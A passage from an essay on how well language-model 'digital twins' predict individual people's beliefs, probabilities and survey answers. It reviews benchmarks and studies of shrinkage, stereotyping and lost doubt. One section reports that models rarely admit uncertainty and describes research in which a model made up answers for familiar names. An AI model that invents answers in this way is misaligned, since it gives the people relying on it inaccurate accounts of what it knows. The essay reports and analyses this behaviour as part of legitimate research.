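A person's previous answer should be easier to beat as a baseline when it is more than a month old. HouseholdBench has two tasks with longer gaps, though they ask for the inflation rate a person expects instead of a probability. One uses the University of Michigan's survey, where the earlier answer is six to eight months old. On the three tasks about the wider economy (these two and the inflation task with ten ranges), Fable 5.1's average rank was 2.0 out of 15, compared with 10.3 for the no-change baseline. The models therefore seem better at predicting how a person's expected inflation rate changes over half a year or more than how her probabilities change in a month.

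The other task is about revising a belief after seeing the outcome. It links each person's first interview in the New York panel to their twelfth, 11 months later. The prompt includes how much the person first expected prices to rise, how much they actually rose between the interviews, and the difference between the two.

A 28-year-old in the Midwest expected prices to rise by 12.4% over the year, but they rose by 2.0% in 11 months. In the last interview, this person expected a rise of about 5.1% over the following year. A model that predicted no change in the person's expectation would have been wrong by 7.3 percentage points, and one that predicted that the person would adopt the recent rate would have been wrong by 3.1. To predict the new expectation accurately, a model has to estimate how far this person moves toward the evidence.

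Huang and colleagues report that Fable 5.1's error was on average 13.6% lower than the baseline's across ten numeric tasks about responses to policies and shocks. That average doesn't show whether models can predict the probabilities people report, because it combines revisions of inflation expectations with outcomes as different as spending after a tax rebate and earnings after a layoff.

On those ten tasks, models tended to predict stronger reactions than people reported. When the New York survey asked what share of a permanent 10% rise in income people would spend or donate, the median answer was 5%, while three leading models predicted 30% to 40%. Models may also overestimate how much people would change their probabilities. One homeowner, who had a 3.0% mortgage when the national average was 6.7%, put the chance of moving within three years at 1%. The homeowner gave the same answer for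 a scenario in which they could keep the low rate after moving, although an economist would expect the chance to rise because this removes a large cost.

The revision task also reduces each person's answer to an average, so two people who both expect 5% inflation look identical even if one is nearly certain and the other spreads probability from 0% to 12%.

### Simulated inflation expectations

HouseholdBench gives models a person's earlier answers. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) tested GPT-3.5 without such answers. They used the Bank of England's quarterly survey, which asks people in the UK how fast prices have risen over the past year and how fast they will rise in future. They chose GPT-3.5 because its training data ended in September 2021 and so didn't cover the surge in inflation that followed. Each prompt described one real respondent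 by gender, age, income, housing, social class and region, and gave recent inflation figures for food, restaurants, energy and other goods.

As a group, the simulated people answered much like the real ones. In February 2023, real respondents thought on average that prices had risen by about 8.6%, while the simulated average was 9.4%, and the spread of answers was almost identical. But the correlation between people's answers and those of their simulated counterparts was effectively zero (−0.01).

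The two results are consistent because Anesti and colleagues produced the spread by raising the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. At a temperature of zero, the simulated answers were too high and too similar to one another. Raising it to 1.5 made the answers match much better as a group, but the extra variety came from chance, not from differences between the people in the prompts. Shuffling the simulated answers among the respondents would have left the group looking just as realistic.

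With the temperature at zero, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.07, depending on the question's time horizon. Randomizing the order of the answer options may have lowered them slightly.

The simulated people's beliefs were also less closely related to each other than real people's. Real people who thought inflation was high now tended to expect high inflation next year, with a correlation of 0.43. Among the simulated people, the correlation was 0.18 at a temperature of zero and 0.08 at 1.5. A client who learned one of Ana's views from such a twin would get a poor idea of what else she believes.

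GPT-3.5 is very old by current standards, and a newer model would probably do better. But demographics also barely helped much stronger models predict ordinary survey answers, so the same few facts would probably still give a newer model little information about the individual.

A company that upgrades the model behind Ana's twin could change the twin's beliefs without any new information from Ana. When Anesti and colleagues removed the inflation figures from the prompt, OpenAI's later models gave higher figures for current inflation than its earlier ones, by about 3 percentage points for each year between release dates. This affected even some models whose stated training data ended before inflation surged. The descriptions of the respondents were the same, so the difference came from the models' own defaults.

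### Matching the spread of a crowd's forecasts

Forecasting websites are another source of probabilities. On Metaculus, anyone can give probabilities for questions about future events, and the site publishes a histogram of the answers. Most research uses only the average answer. *FOReCAst* (2025), a benchmark built from Metaculus questions, judges a model's confidence against the community's combined forecast and leaves disagreement among forecasters to future work.

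Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, trained a small model using the whole histogram of human forecasts. The model takes a question and a larger model's forecast, and returns a range of possible probabilities with a weight on each. Training rewarded it both for predicting what happened and for matching the spread of human forecasts.

A model can't learn from outcomes how much people's probabilities differ. If everyone in a crowd says 60%, the average is the same as if half say 40% and half say 80%, and we can't distinguish the two crowds from a single yes-or-no outcome.

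Adding the human forecasts brought the predicted spread closer to the real one, but the match was still far from perfect. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match and has no upper limit. For three of the larger models, it fell from 11–12 to 9–10. For Claude Sonnet 4, it fell only from 9.0 to 8.8, which is within the variation between training runs.

Dai and colleagues had only market prices for the questions from Polymarket, a betting site, so they used the spread of prices over time in place of a measure of disagreement between people. In this data, a market that moves from 40% to 80% as news comes in looks the same as a crowd split between those two estimates.

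Even if a model perfectly predicted the spread of a crowd's probabilities, that wouldn't show where Ana's falls. But the prediction would give a reader of her emails better starting probabilities for Bayes' rule, because they would come from what people believe and not from the model's own estimate about the job.

### Recovering a forecaster's number from her reasons

HouseholdBench tests models that are given a person's earlier probabilities as numbers, and the inflation study tests models that are given almost no information about the person. A program wrote HouseholdBench's prompts in full sentences from survey fields, and they contain no hedges, arguments, jokes or recordings. A twin usually falls between these two cases, because it has plenty of the person's own words but not their probabilities as numbers.

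Many participants in forecasting tournaments explain their forecasts in writing, so tournament data could be used to test how well a model infers a person's probability from the explanation alone, with the number hidden. No published study seems to have run this test.

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 55,463 pairs of forecasts and explanations, which is close to the data needed to answer this question. The pairs came from the Good Judgment Project, a team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. The explanations were short, with a median of 35 words. GPT-4o scored each one for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using statistics or oversimplifying, and the researchers used the scores to predict each forecast's accuracy.

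The predictions worked fairly well for forecasters, with a correlation of 0.51 between their scores and their accuracy over a season, but only weakly for single forecasts, with a correlation of 0.19. But although an explanation that relies on gut feeling is a reason to doubt a forecast of 90%, it doesn't suggest that the forecaster believes a different number.

One of the 60 patterns was whether the explanation fits the forecast, and GPT-4o found at least some sign of a fit in nearly every case. This is only weak evidence that the explanations contain information about the forecasts, because GPT-4o had already seen each forecast, and an explanation that fits 70% may fit 55% or 85% just as well.

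In the tournament's last season, forecasters on a parallel website read selected explanations as "tips", with the author's probability left out. They rated how useful each tip was, but nobody asked them to guess the probability. Their guesses would have provided a human benchmark for the missing experiment.

The earlier paper *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts* (2021) used forecasters' written reasons from a related site to predict the answers to questions. Including the reasons improved the models' predictions, at least during the first three-quarters of the time a question was open. The models had no information about who wrote each reason, so they couldn't learn how any one forecaster uses words.

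### What the missing experiment would show

Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 85% chance when the crowd's median is 60%. A model given only the question might predict the crowd's 60%, an error of 0.25. If the model also gets her explanation, with any percentages removed, and predicts 75%, the error falls to 0.10. If it also gets a dozen of her earlier explanations with their numbers and predicts 82%, the error falls to 0.03.

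Averaged over thousands of forecasts, the first improvement would measure how well a person's words convey her credence to a stranger, and the second would measure how much knowing her habits helps. If there were neither improvement, a model that seemed to infer people's confidence from their writing would just be guessing what most people think. The comparison would be most informative for forecasters whose probabilities are far from the crowd's. Karvetski and colleagues have already calculated a crowd median for each forecast, using the 11 forecasts that other people made just before it.

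Researchers could use the same data to test whether a model's knowledge of outcomes affects its estimates of what forecasters believed. A current model has probably learned how the events of 2011 to 2015 turned out. If two forecasters both said 70% and argued equally firmly, but only one of the events happened, the model should give the same estimate for both. If its estimates across such pairs were consistently higher for the events that happened, its knowledge of the outcomes would be influencing them.

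Newer questions would avoid this problem. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) notes that Metaculus forecasters could attach reasons to their forecasts and that all of this text is online. Researchers would also need each forecaster's probability, since the histograms Dai and colleagues used don't show who gave which forecast.

A good result with tournament forecasters would probably overstate how well models can predict the probabilities that someone like Ana would report. These forecasters practice putting numbers on their beliefs, and they write to explain a number they have just chosen. Ana writes to reassure a client or hurry a supplier, and she may not have had a number in mind.

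## Why do models misrepresent people with minority views?

A model can represent someone who agrees with the crowd just by predicting the crowd's view. To represent a forecaster who says 85% when the crowd says 60%, it needs evidence about her in particular, and that evidence has to outweigh what the model has learned about other people.

A person can belong to a minority group, or hold a view that few people in any group share. Suppose few builders are women, and women in the trade worry more about late payment than men do. If Ana, a builder, shares that worry and a model fails to predict it, the model has misrepresented a minority group she belongs to. Suppose Ana also expects the city to cancel its planned rail line, and almost no other builders of either sex do. A model could represent builders' views on the rail line exactly, including women's, and still be wrong about hers. Better data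 on women builders would fix the error about late payment but not the one about the rail line.

### What sound statistics does to a dissenter

Suppose 10% of builders have a credence of 0.9 that the city will cancel the line, and the other 90% have a credence of 0.2. With no other information, the best estimate for any builder is the average, 0.27. Then the model reads an email in which Ana grumbles about the transport department. Builders who expect the cancellation are three times as likely as the others to write such an email. By Bayes' rule, the chance that Ana is one of them is

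(0.1 × 3) ÷ (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.25

and the best average estimate of her credence is

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375

If Ana expects the cancellation, this estimate is off by 0.525, and if she doesn't, it is off by 0.175. Although the model used the email correctly, in the first case it describes Ana as expecting the line to go ahead when she is nearly sure it will be cancelled. This is another example of shrinkage, which causes the largest errors for dissenters because their views are furthest from the typical one.

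More evidence helps. Each further clue of the same strength triples the odds that Ana is a dissenter, provided it is independent of the others:

| Clues | Chance that she is a dissenter | Estimate | Error if she is | Error if she isn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.375 | 0.525 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.725 | 0.175 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 90% | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.63 |

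A long record can contain less evidence than it seems to, because ten emails with the same complaint are not ten independent clues. It also takes more evidence to infer a rarer view. If only 1% of builders expected the cancellation, four clues would raise the chance that Ana is one of them to just 45%.

The estimate of 0.375 has the smallest expected squared error, but the median, here 0.2, again has the smallest expected absolute error. A model that answers 0.2 is exactly right about three-quarters of the builders who would write Ana's email and off by 0.7 for the dissenters. A benchmark that averages absolute errors or counts exact matches therefore rewards a model for giving dissenters the majority's view until the evidence shows that they are more likely than not to be dissenters.

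No builder in this example has a credence of 0.375. It would be more useful to report that Ana's credence is probably 0.2, with a one-in-four chance that it is 0.9, because a client would then know to ask her.

### How models do on people with rare answers

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, looked for this pattern in a repeated survey of Dutch households. They described each person to a model using 34 background facts, with or without material from the person's answers before 2023. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 then predicted the same people's later answers to two sets of questions, with 500 people for each set.

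The researchers measured how unusual each person's answers were. An answer that 70% of respondents gave had a rarity of 0.3, and a person's rarity was the average across their answers. The researchers also measured how divided people were on each question. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy was about 0.75 for the most typical people on the questions with the most agreement. It fell as people's answers became rarer and as questions became more divisive.

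Accuracy hardly varied by gender, age or type of household. So a model can be about equally accurate for men and women, or for the young and the old, and still be much less accurate for unusual people within each group. But this result doesn't show that models are accurate for minority groups in general, because the comparison didn't cover ethnicity, religion or party.

Some of the pattern follows from how Jia and colleagues defined rarity, since a program that gave everyone the most common answer would also be right most often about the people who usually give it. The models also improved little on their defaults, which is more telling. On the panel's regular questions about subjects such as health, work and politics, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers without any information about the respondent and 53.1% with the best version of the person's record.

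The personas also did not preserve which people resembled each other. Jia and colleagues clustered people by their real answers and again by their personas' answers, and the two groupings generally had little in common. If Ana belongs to a small set of people with an unusual combination of views, her persona will probably not be grouped with theirs.

### Errors about whole groups

Shrinkage can't explain why a model gets a group's average wrong. If a model has accurate information about who belongs to a group and what its members typically think, sound estimates will be too high for some members and too low for others, and these errors will cancel out. In the rail line example, the estimates for all builders would average 0.27, however little information the model had about each one.

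*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study by the American polling organization Pew Research Center, reports errors of this kind. Pew's researchers gave AI models profile information to create digital twins, then compared the twins' survey answers with high-quality polls of real people. The twins did a poor job of estimating public opinion, and their errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Republicans are a large group in the United States, so a lack of people to learn from can't explain all of these errors.

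The twins also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal, according to the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*. This misrepresents people who disagree with those answers. For example, if 20% of a group rejects a claim but only 2% of the group's twins do, at least nine in ten of the dissenters have a twin that contradicts them. Pew's business is polling people, which it considers essential to measuring public opinion, so it isn't a neutral party, but other researchers have found similar problems.

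*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. Giving every group the survey's average answer was more accurate than using the models' answers for specific groups. The models' answers were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. This partly agrees with the Columbia study, whose twins best matched people with more education and higher incomes.

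Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result, reports a similar contrast between totals and groups. Its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* says that in the company's first test, simulated samples came within four percentage points of the real totals on frequently asked political questions. The average error for subgroups was 10 points, and for the smallest it could reach 30. Some of this error comes from sampling error in the human data, since a random sample of 50 people has a margin of error of about 14 points. But Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that the model predicted approval for about 20% of the people who disapproved of Donald Trump, which sampling error can't explain.

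### Flattened and exaggerated at the same time

Researchers often say that models "flatten" groups, but they use the word for two different errors. A model can make the members of a group too similar to one another, or it can make different groups too similar. The distinction matters because the first error can also make groups look more different than they are.

Suppose two equally large groups have average credences of 0.4 and 0.5 in some claim. Within each group, the standard deviation, which measures how far people typically are from their group's average, is 0.25. Group membership then explains only about 4% of the variation in credences. If a model gets both averages right but reduces the standard deviation within each group to 0.05, group membership explains 50% of the variation, and almost everyone looks like a typical member of their group.

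*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) measured this share for four models, using surveys of American attitudes and values surveys from 63 countries. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to about 67% in the models' answers. These shares correspond to correlations of roughly 0.12 and 0.82. Ana's politics barely help predict whether she trusts banks, but a model that knew her politics might answer as if they almost determined it.

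The models also exaggerated the gaps between groups. When Chen and colleagues used the simulated answers to choose which group of people to target, the gaps were two to four times too large, and they chose the wrong group in at least half of the cases. The more capable models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one, and often more strongly.

Other studies found that models make groups too similar. *Necessary for What?* (2026) reports that models preserved differences in people's circumstances but shrank or even reversed differences in their attitudes, especially for religion and ethnic origin. Ratto found errors in both directions, depending on the topic. For example, models erased real differences in access to services but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race. They also rarely reproduced which groups differed most.

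These results are easier to reconcile if models capture only roughly how groups differ. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. It divided World Values Survey respondents into more than 600 groups by country, age, education and other characteristics. One score measured how close a model's answers were to each group's real answers. Another, called structure, measured whether the groups that differed most in the survey also differed most in the model's answers. Both scores have a maximum of 1, and a structure score of 0 means the model recovered none of the pattern of differences between groups.

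The median score was about 0.83 for accuracy and 0.06 for structure. A model can score high on accuracy by giving every group roughly the same plausible answer, so accuracy alone can be misleading. Random variation in the survey's smaller groups probably lowers the structure score somewhat. Still, even models whose answers varied between groups at least as much as the survey's rarely assigned that variation to the right groups.

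Adding demographic facts to Ana's prompt can therefore make the answer look more personal while moving it away from what she believes. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested this by changing one demographic fact at a time in otherwise identical prompts. The models' answers changed with every fact, including some that made no corresponding difference to people's answers.

### Whose words a model learns from

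A model's training text doesn't represent people in proportion to their numbers. Suppose the builders who expect the cancellation are 10% of all builders but rarely post online, so they wrote only 2% of what builders have published about the line. A model that treats a group's share of the text as its share of the people starts with a 2% chance that Ana is one of them. The email that should have raised her estimate to 0.375 then raises it only to 0.24. The same mistake can make a model overestimate how common a minority's views are when that minority writes a great deal.

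Text also contains more descriptions of some groups by outsiders than by their own members. People seldom state their identity when they write, so a phrase like "a blind person" often comes from somebody who isn't blind. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether models had therefore learned outsiders' ideas of a group. Their 3,200 participants included members of 16 demographic groups, who gave their own answers, and other people, who answered as they imagined members of those groups would. The researchers then checked which set of answers the models' answers resembled more.

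One question was what it is like to belong to the group in American society. Wang and colleagues used four models and six measures of similarity, which gave 24 comparisons for each group. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. They suggest that White people rarely mention their own race, so much of the text that mentions it comes from others.

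When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. There's no reason to expect a blind person to mention this, though a sighted person might imagine that blindness would dominate a blind person's thoughts about immigration. This kind of misrepresentation disappeared on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive, where people's identities made little difference to their answers.

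Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the models' answers closer to what Black participants wrote about themselves, though not all the way. This fits the explanation, because writing appears with its author's name much more often than with such a label. The models tested date from 2023. Wang and colleagues limit their argument to models that first learn by predicting online text, and make no claims about models that learn in other ways, such as from human feedback during that first stage.

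The models' answers also varied too little within each group. Wang and colleagues blame the standard training objective, which rewards a model for making the actual next word probable and so, they argue, discourages less common answers. This explanation is incomplete because the objective is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. If 10% of writers disagree with the rest, a model scores best by giving their words a 10% probability. The variety is more likely to be lost later, when a program picks the most probable answer or further training narrows the range. Raising the temperature restores some variety, but as the inflation study showed, random variety doesn't make any simulated person more like the real one.

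### Approved answers and conflicting clues

After learning from text, most commercial models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains them toward answers that human raters prefer. This is useful in an assistant but could be harmful in a twin, because its principal may hold views that the raters would have marked down.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) think this happens. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, they tested three models on 16 questions about gender, politics and religion, using the profiles of 100 real respondents. To get more varied answers, they had the models write several claims about how each demographic fact might affect a person's view, then use those claims to answer as the person. On half the questions, the claims all took the same side whatever the person's demographics.

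The study can't show that human feedback was the cause, because it didn't compare models before and after that training. One of its examples also fits the explanation poorly. The models consistently supported the government's right to use video surveillance in public areas, which is not a widely accepted moral principle. They may have default opinions, some from human feedback and some from elsewhere. A twin with the wrong default would misrepresent its principal whatever the source, but a company trying to fix it would need to know the source.

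Yu and colleagues also found that models handle conflicting clues badly. One respondent, a man born in the 1970s with a middle level of education, agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. A model wrote one claim in favor of that view based on his sex and another against it based on his education. It then predicted that he would disagree, and its explanation repeated the argument for equal access without weighing the other claim.

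A single wrong prediction proves little, because if most men with his profile disagree with the statement, "disagree" was the best guess. The model's reasoning is more worrying. If his sex doubled the odds that he would agree and his education halved them, the two together would leave the odds unchanged. A model that ignores one of them will be too confident about people whose characteristics point in different directions. This is often true of dissenters, because most of what we know about them suggests the view they reject.

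### Does a fuller record solve the problem?

Most of the studies that found stereotyping gave models only demographic facts, and Chen and colleagues explicitly limit their conclusions to such prompts. One obvious explanation is that models stereotype people because the prompts contain no other information about them. If so, the stereotyping should stop when models are given more information.

Good evidence supports part of this reply. In Park and colleagues' study, adding interviews and survey answers made twins less like the model's generic respondent and more like the people they represented. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews earlier work and also concludes that interviews and training on survey data improve fidelity. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes Anacreon, a system that draws on what people reveal about themselves in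 public text. Its developers report the best accuracy so far for individuals in a narrow population, but say they haven't yet shown that it reproduces a whole population. People who leave plenty of public text are also unlikely to be typical of a whole population.

But more data doesn't always help much. In Jia and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 matched 50.7% of answers to the regular questions with background facts alone and 53.1% with the best version of the person's earlier answers. On the one-off topical questions, GPT-5.4 improved by at most one percentage point. In *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Morris, Leff and Enns added people's voting history and a measure of their attitudes, and switched to GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning. Neither change reliably improved accuracy, and the added data sometimes reduced it. This was another Verasight study, so the company has an interest in these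 results too.

Training on data from the right population doesn't necessarily help either. da Silva and colleagues fine-tuned models on Mexican survey answers. On average, this brought the models closer to Mexico's overall average but did not make them better at capturing differences between groups of Mexicans. They would therefore have represented a Mexican with unusual views no better than before.

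A longer record should help a model represent a dissenter when it contains evidence about the subject on which she dissents. Hundreds of answers about Ana's personality, home and work might leave a model's estimate for the rail line close to 0.27, because builders who expect the cancellation may otherwise be much like other builders. One blunt remark about the line could change the estimate far more. If the dissenters are 100 times as likely as other builders to write "they'll never build it", that sentence raises the chance that Ana is one of them from 10% to 92% and the estimate of her credence to 0.84.

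## What happens to a person's doubt and indecision?

A client asks Ana's twin how likely Ana thinks the council is to approve a block of flats on the old dairy site, and the twin answers 50%. Ana may have read both the plans and the objections and decided that approval is as likely as not. She may instead have a firm opinion that the model can't identify. If her emails fit a credence of 5% and a credence of 95% equally well, averaging the two also gives 50%. Or she may never have thought about the dairy site.

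Suppose the twin can buy a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the council approves. If Ana is torn, the ticket is worth $50 to her, so buying it gains her $20 by her own estimate. If her credence is 0.05 or 0.95, the ticket is worth $5 or $95 to her, so she either loses $25 or gains $65, which also averages to a gain of $20.

The difference matters if the twin can ask Ana before buying. If she is torn, she would say 50% and the twin would buy the ticket as planned, so asking gains nothing. In the other case, the twin could skip the ticket unless she said 95%, which would raise the average gain by $12.50, to $32.50. A stored "50%" doesn't distinguish the two cases.

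| What lies behind the 50% | What the model should store | A faithful report to the client |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is torn | A credence of 0.5 | "She thinks it could go either way." |
| The model can't tell which side she is on | 0.05 or 0.95, equally likely | "She probably has a firm view, but I don't know which." |
| Ana has never considered the question | A blank | "She hasn't thought about it." |

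Ana's emails leave out most of what she has thought about, so it is hard to tell which questions she has never considered. The topic gives some indication, since nearly every builder has a view on house prices but few have one on the wording of drainage easements.

Torn people also give different answers on different days. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a theory by Zaller and Feldman in which a survey answer is an average over the considerations that come to mind at that moment. Suppose Ana knows six reasons to expect approval and four to expect refusal, and three of the ten come to mind at random when someone asks. Most of the three will favor approval in 80 of the 120 combinations, so she will say "yes" two-thirds of the time. A twin that weighs all ten reasons and gives the better-supported answer will say "yes" every time. It will usually match her, but its answers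 won't show that she wavers.

### When people say "not sure"

Smith and colleagues' Pew study examined certainty and factual knowledge in a separate chapter from its main comparison of opinions. This makes sense because a twin could match every opinion Ana gives and still answer all the questions she would have left blank.

How often someone answers "not sure" depends partly on the person. Pew Research Center's *Less engaged Americans are more likely to say they are unsure* reports a 2025 survey with four knowledge questions, in which people who paid less attention to news and civic life were more likely to answer "not sure" at least once. A twin of a less engaged person should therefore give that answer more often than a twin of someone who follows the news closely. But the twins in the Columbia study tended to answer factual questions perfectly.

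"Don't know" can also hide a fairly strong belief. Pew Research Center (2010) explained that someone who is pretty sure, but not certain, that unemployment is close to 10% might choose "don't know" because it is literally true. Her credence could be 0.85. Other people choose "neither agree nor disagree" when they mean "I don't know", a habit that Sturgis, Roberts and Smith studied (cited in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, 2026). A model that copies that answer can misrepresent the person, just as it can by copying a "50%" that means "no idea".

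If a survey doesn't offer "don't know", people with no opinion have to pick an answer. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* argues that this can make answers more random when people have little information about a topic, especially among less knowledgeable groups. A twin built from such a survey would treat those guesses as opinions and might infer other opinions from them.

Tests of simulated respondents often leave out doubt. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) removes "don't know" answers and refusals, then rescales the remaining answers to add up to 100%. If 36% of people say yes, 24% say no and 40% don't know, the simulation has to match a population that is 60% yes and 40% no. This keeps the comparison fair, since the simulated people couldn't abstain, but the test doesn't penalize a model for inventing opinions for the 40% who don't know.

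### Why models answer anyway

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes language models as "notoriously reluctant to admit uncertainty". Part of the reason is how developers train and test them. *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (Naru News, 2026) describes a research paper that classed nine of ten widely used AI tests as giving no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can score better than leaving a blank. The article adds that the human preferences used in the last stage of training may also help the habit persist.

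The same article describes Anthropic research on a model whose "I don't know" circuit was on by default. Familiar names switched it off, sometimes even when the model didn't have the answer, and in those cases the model made one up. This may be a particular risk for twins, because a prompt with forty of Ana's emails makes her very familiar to the model without revealing what she thinks about the dairy site.

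Doubt can also disappear when a program turns the model's probabilities into an answer. Suppose a model gives a 45% probability that Ana will say "yes", 35% that she will say "no" and 20% that she will say "not sure". "Yes" is the best single guess. But if a thousand digital twins have the same probabilities and each gives its best guess, all of them will say "yes", when about 200 should have said "not sure".

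If 60% of people say yes, 40% say no and nothing distinguishes the two groups, a model that always predicts "yes" will match the most individual answers. Choosing a model by its matches therefore means choosing one whose simulated people never disagree. This is why, as the full title of *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* puts it, such changes "can worsen distributional fit".

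### Answers that nobody gives

Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, measured how many answers disappear in this way. He had models answer survey questions as 500 simulated people, each described by only four demographic facts. The questions let respondents tick several options. Each simulated person answered twice, once by listing the options that applied and once by giving every option a probability from 0 to 100.

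The three surveys that allowed the fairest comparison had 128 options, counting each option once for every model tested. When the simulated people listed their answers, 66 of these options went unchosen. Some of them were fairly common answers among real people. About 22% of real Americans said they had visited an emergency room, but with two of the five models no simulated American did. In Germany, 23% of real people named immigration as one of the most important issues, but with two of the three models no simulated German did. Across all six surveys, every simulated person gave the same answer on 100 of 206 options, including 15 that they all ticked. Smith and colleagues likewise found that Pew's twins made some answers look nearly universal.

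When the simulated people gave probabilities instead, no option disappeared. Doudkin warns against reading too much into this, because any probability above zero is enough to keep an option from disappearing. He adds that a simulated person who gives four options 70%, 20%, 5% and 5% might still pick the first one every time. The model's temperature doesn't explain the difference between the two formats, since using the same temperature for both changed almost nothing. The prompt's instruction to answer with what was "typical and plausible" doesn't explain it either, since just as many options went unchosen when that phrase was removed.

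A real respondent knows whether she has been to an emergency room, so if a model gives her a 22% chance of having been, that number reflects only the model's uncertainty. If the model must answer yes or no, its best guess is "no" for her and for everyone like her. Those answers leave out the visits that some of them did make, which is a serious error about the group even though "no" is not a bad guess about any one person. On a question like the dairy site, Ana may be unsure herself, so the same 22% could mix her doubt with the model's uncertainty.

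### Four ways to get an answer

Researchers can take one answer from a model, repeat the question many times, read the probabilities the model assigns to the possible next words, or ask it to write out a probability for each answer. These methods can give different results for the same question about the same person.

| Method | What it measures | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | One possible answer from the twin | Contains no information about doubt |
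| Repeated answers | How often the twin gives each answer | Depends on the temperature and the number of repeats |
| Probabilities of the next word | How strongly the model favors each answer option as its next word | Depends on the order and labels of the options |
| Probabilities the model writes out | The model's stated judgment | May not match the answers it gives |

Changing the temperature alone can turn a near tie into a clear preference. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model assigns 55% to "yes" and 45% to "no", the twin will answer "yes" 73% of the time at a temperature of 0.2, and always at a temperature of zero. Even at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, a percentage based on 20 repeats is typically off by 11 points.

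Reading the next-word probabilities avoids having to repeat the question, but they may not predict what the model writes. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) reviews earlier work showing that, for models trained to follow instructions, the probabilities for the first word often don't match the answer in the text. That work also shows that survey answers depend strongly on the order and labels of the options, and that correcting for this moves the answers toward an even split. A twin's apparent conviction may therefore come partly from which option was labeled "A".

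Probabilities that a model writes out can also be inconsistent. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) describes research on models whose answers contradict their own judgments of those answers. In Doudkin's German survey, people could name at most two issues, so the probabilities should have added up to no more than 200%. Two of the three models gave probabilities that added up to 620% and 760%.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested a new kind of model that returns a probability for each point on a rating scale instead of writing text. They gave 14 of these models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and 68 statements about work, then turned each set of probabilities into a single answer by rounding the average, taking the most probable point or drawing a point at random.

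The choice of method matters most when a model's probabilities are split between opposing answers. Suppose it gives a 48% probability that Ana will answer 1 on a five-point scale, 10% that she will answer 3 and 42% that she will answer 5. The average is 2.88, which rounds to 3, so the twin gives the neutral answer despite its 10% probability. Taking the most probable answer gives 1 and discards the 42% probability that she holds the opposite view. A random draw will usually give 1 or 5, but it will be on the wrong side almost as often as the right one.

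Averaged over all 100 people, the models' full probabilities came much closer to the real spread of answers than their rounded answers did. But all 14 models predicted each person's own answers less accurately than a forecast based on how often other employees gave each answer. The profiles contained little information that helped predict answers, since even a statistical model trained on real answers beat those frequencies by only 1%.

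When the question is "Will the council approve the flats?", none of the four methods can distinguish between Ana being torn and the model not knowing her view. Both cases can give 50% yes and 50% no. A better question is what probability *Ana* would give, with the model spreading its own probability over her possible replies and the possibility that she has no view. If she is torn, most of it should go to replies near 50%. If the model can't tell which side she is on, most of it should go to replies near 5% and 95%. This would separate Ana's doubt from the model's, though the model's figures would still need checking against real people's replies.

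### Simulated people who make too much sense

A person can be sure of each of her opinions even if they don't fit together, but simulated people hold such mixed opinions less than real people do. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min gave three models the demographics, party and ideology of real respondents to three American surveys. The simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced of the three models, was the most extreme on every measure, but it answered all of a person's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent.

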